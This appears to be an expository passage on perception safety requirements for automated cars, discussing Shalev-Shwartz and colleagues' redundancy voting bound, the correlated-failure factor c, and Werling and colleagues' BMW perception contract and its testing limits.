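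Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues judge measurement errors by their effect on the car's decisions, as a perception contract does. A car at 30 metres per second has to brake at once for a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead in its lane, but not for one on the roadside. A position error of 5 metres, only 3.3 per cent of the distance, can make the car mistake one case for the other. They therefore measure sideways position in lane widths and allow larger errors along the road. They require that, with high probability, the decision based on the percept is almost as good as the decision based on the truth.

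This requirement applies to single frames and is meant for comfort. The paper omits a multi-frame version, which it calls conceptually straightforward. It also measures the probability on recordings of human driving, assuming that the automated car's own driving changes the images very little. Dean and colleagues' work on errors that grow as the vehicle leaves its training data shows that this assumption can fail.

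For errors that endanger people, the target is one fatal accident per 10⁹ hours. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead propose three separately built subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each makes either kind of mistake, a missed danger or a false alarm, with probability at most p per hour, then

probability that the vote is wrong ≤ 6 × c × p²

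The number c is the factor by which two subsystems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. If c is 1, p can be as high as 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and a developer can test each subsystem with about 10⁵ hours of recordings.

The paper argues that c is small but doesn't measure it. Radar works in bad weather but metal objects may confuse it, while cameras handle metal objects better but work less well in bad weather. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects in fog, while lidar tends to report objects that aren't there.

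However, c can be large even if nothing connects the sensors directly. Suppose two subsystems fail only in the worst hour out of every thousand, for example in a snowstorm, and independently of each other within that hour. Each still has an average p of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, but c is 1,000. The vote then fails once in a million hours, which is the paper's figure for fatal accidents with human drivers. The paper argues that in bad weather the affected sensors would make the car drive slowly, which would reduce the harm.

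Showing directly that c is at most 10 would take about 1.8 billion hours without a joint failure, more than the billion hours that redundancy was supposed to make unnecessary. A developer could get by with less data by counting milder errors, which are frequent enough to show how often two sensors err together. But the developer would then have to assume that dangerous errors coincide in the same proportion.

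Werling and colleagues show the same effect with smaller numbers. In their example, three sensors meet 1,000 pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them, and the car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian. Assuming independent failures, they estimate that the vote fails for 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000. That is about 90 times lower than the lowest rate the 1,000 encounters could support without the assumption, even if no two sensors missed the same pedestrian. If the second and third sensors had missed the same pedestrian, each sensor's number of misses would be unchanged, but the estimate without the assumption would be 2 in 1,000.

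The framework starts by assuming independence and analyzes dependent performance separately. It also tries to prevent common failures, for example by training the camera, lidar and radar networks on independent data.

Some causes of faults affect every sensor, whatever its technology. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that methods for combining sensors often assume that faults are independent. That assumption is reasonable when sunlight blinds a camera and the radar keeps working, but not for software or calibration faults. Software can freeze or delay the data before the sensors are combined. A calibration fault shifts the positions a sensor reports while the sensor still appears healthy. The shift is the same in every frame, so neither voting nor filtering removes it.

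*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier work. Different sensors preserve different parts of the information a car needs, so a developer should judge redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors. Three sensors that all work badly in one region around the car, such as close to its rear corner, provide no redundancy there.

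### What a developer has published

The BMW framework comes closest to a public perception contract from a car maker. Werling and colleagues derive one requirement from the example of the car stopped between two lanes. It occurs once in 50 hours, and they assume that it would kill someone in a tenth of cases if the system didn't react. They allow one death in 10⁹ hours from this hazard, so the system may fail in at most

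10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

of these encounters, or 1 in 2 million. With three independent channels and a two-out-of-three vote, each channel may fail in about 1 encounter in 2,450. A single cause that blinds two channels in one encounter in a million would already exceed the allowance twice over. The channels also appear to share the estimates of the lane and of the car's own speed, whose errors the example neglects.

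For each channel, the framework then defines a single number, the distance at which the tracker first reports the stopped car's critical corner and speed to within set tolerances. This is a contract on the tracker's output, not on single frames. Consecutive misses, slow tracks and drifting errors all shorten the distance, so the one measurement from each encounter already accounts for correlation over time, and no linking expression is needed. The number is continuous because a late detection may still let the approaching car slow down before impact, which a pass-or-fail result would ignore.

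Correlation between channels still has to be measured, which is difficult when encounters are rare. Staging the scene on a test track can help, but Werling and colleagues consider 2 million repetitions infeasible. Even a rough check of one channel needs 2,450 encounters, which would take over 120,000 hours of ordinary driving at 1 encounter per 50 hours.

Restricting the operational design domain can remove some common causes of failure. The system in their example doesn't operate in rain or at construction sites. Rain impairs both cameras and lidar, so excluding it supports the assumption that the sensors fail independently and makes each sensor's task easier. After release, the developer monitors the cars and can switch the system off on particular stretches of road if they behave differently from the model.

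The paper shows the form of a contract but doesn't give the real tolerances, distances or failure rates of the BMW system, and by its own account its examples give up some realism for clarity. It is still more specific than some earlier public documents. Salay and colleagues found that the most detailed claims in the 2021 safety framework of Aurora, a developer of self-driving vehicles, were claims such as that its engineering process was appropriate, with no figures for any component. To check BMW's argument, an outsider would need the measured detection distances for each encounter and channel, including which channels were late to detect the same car.
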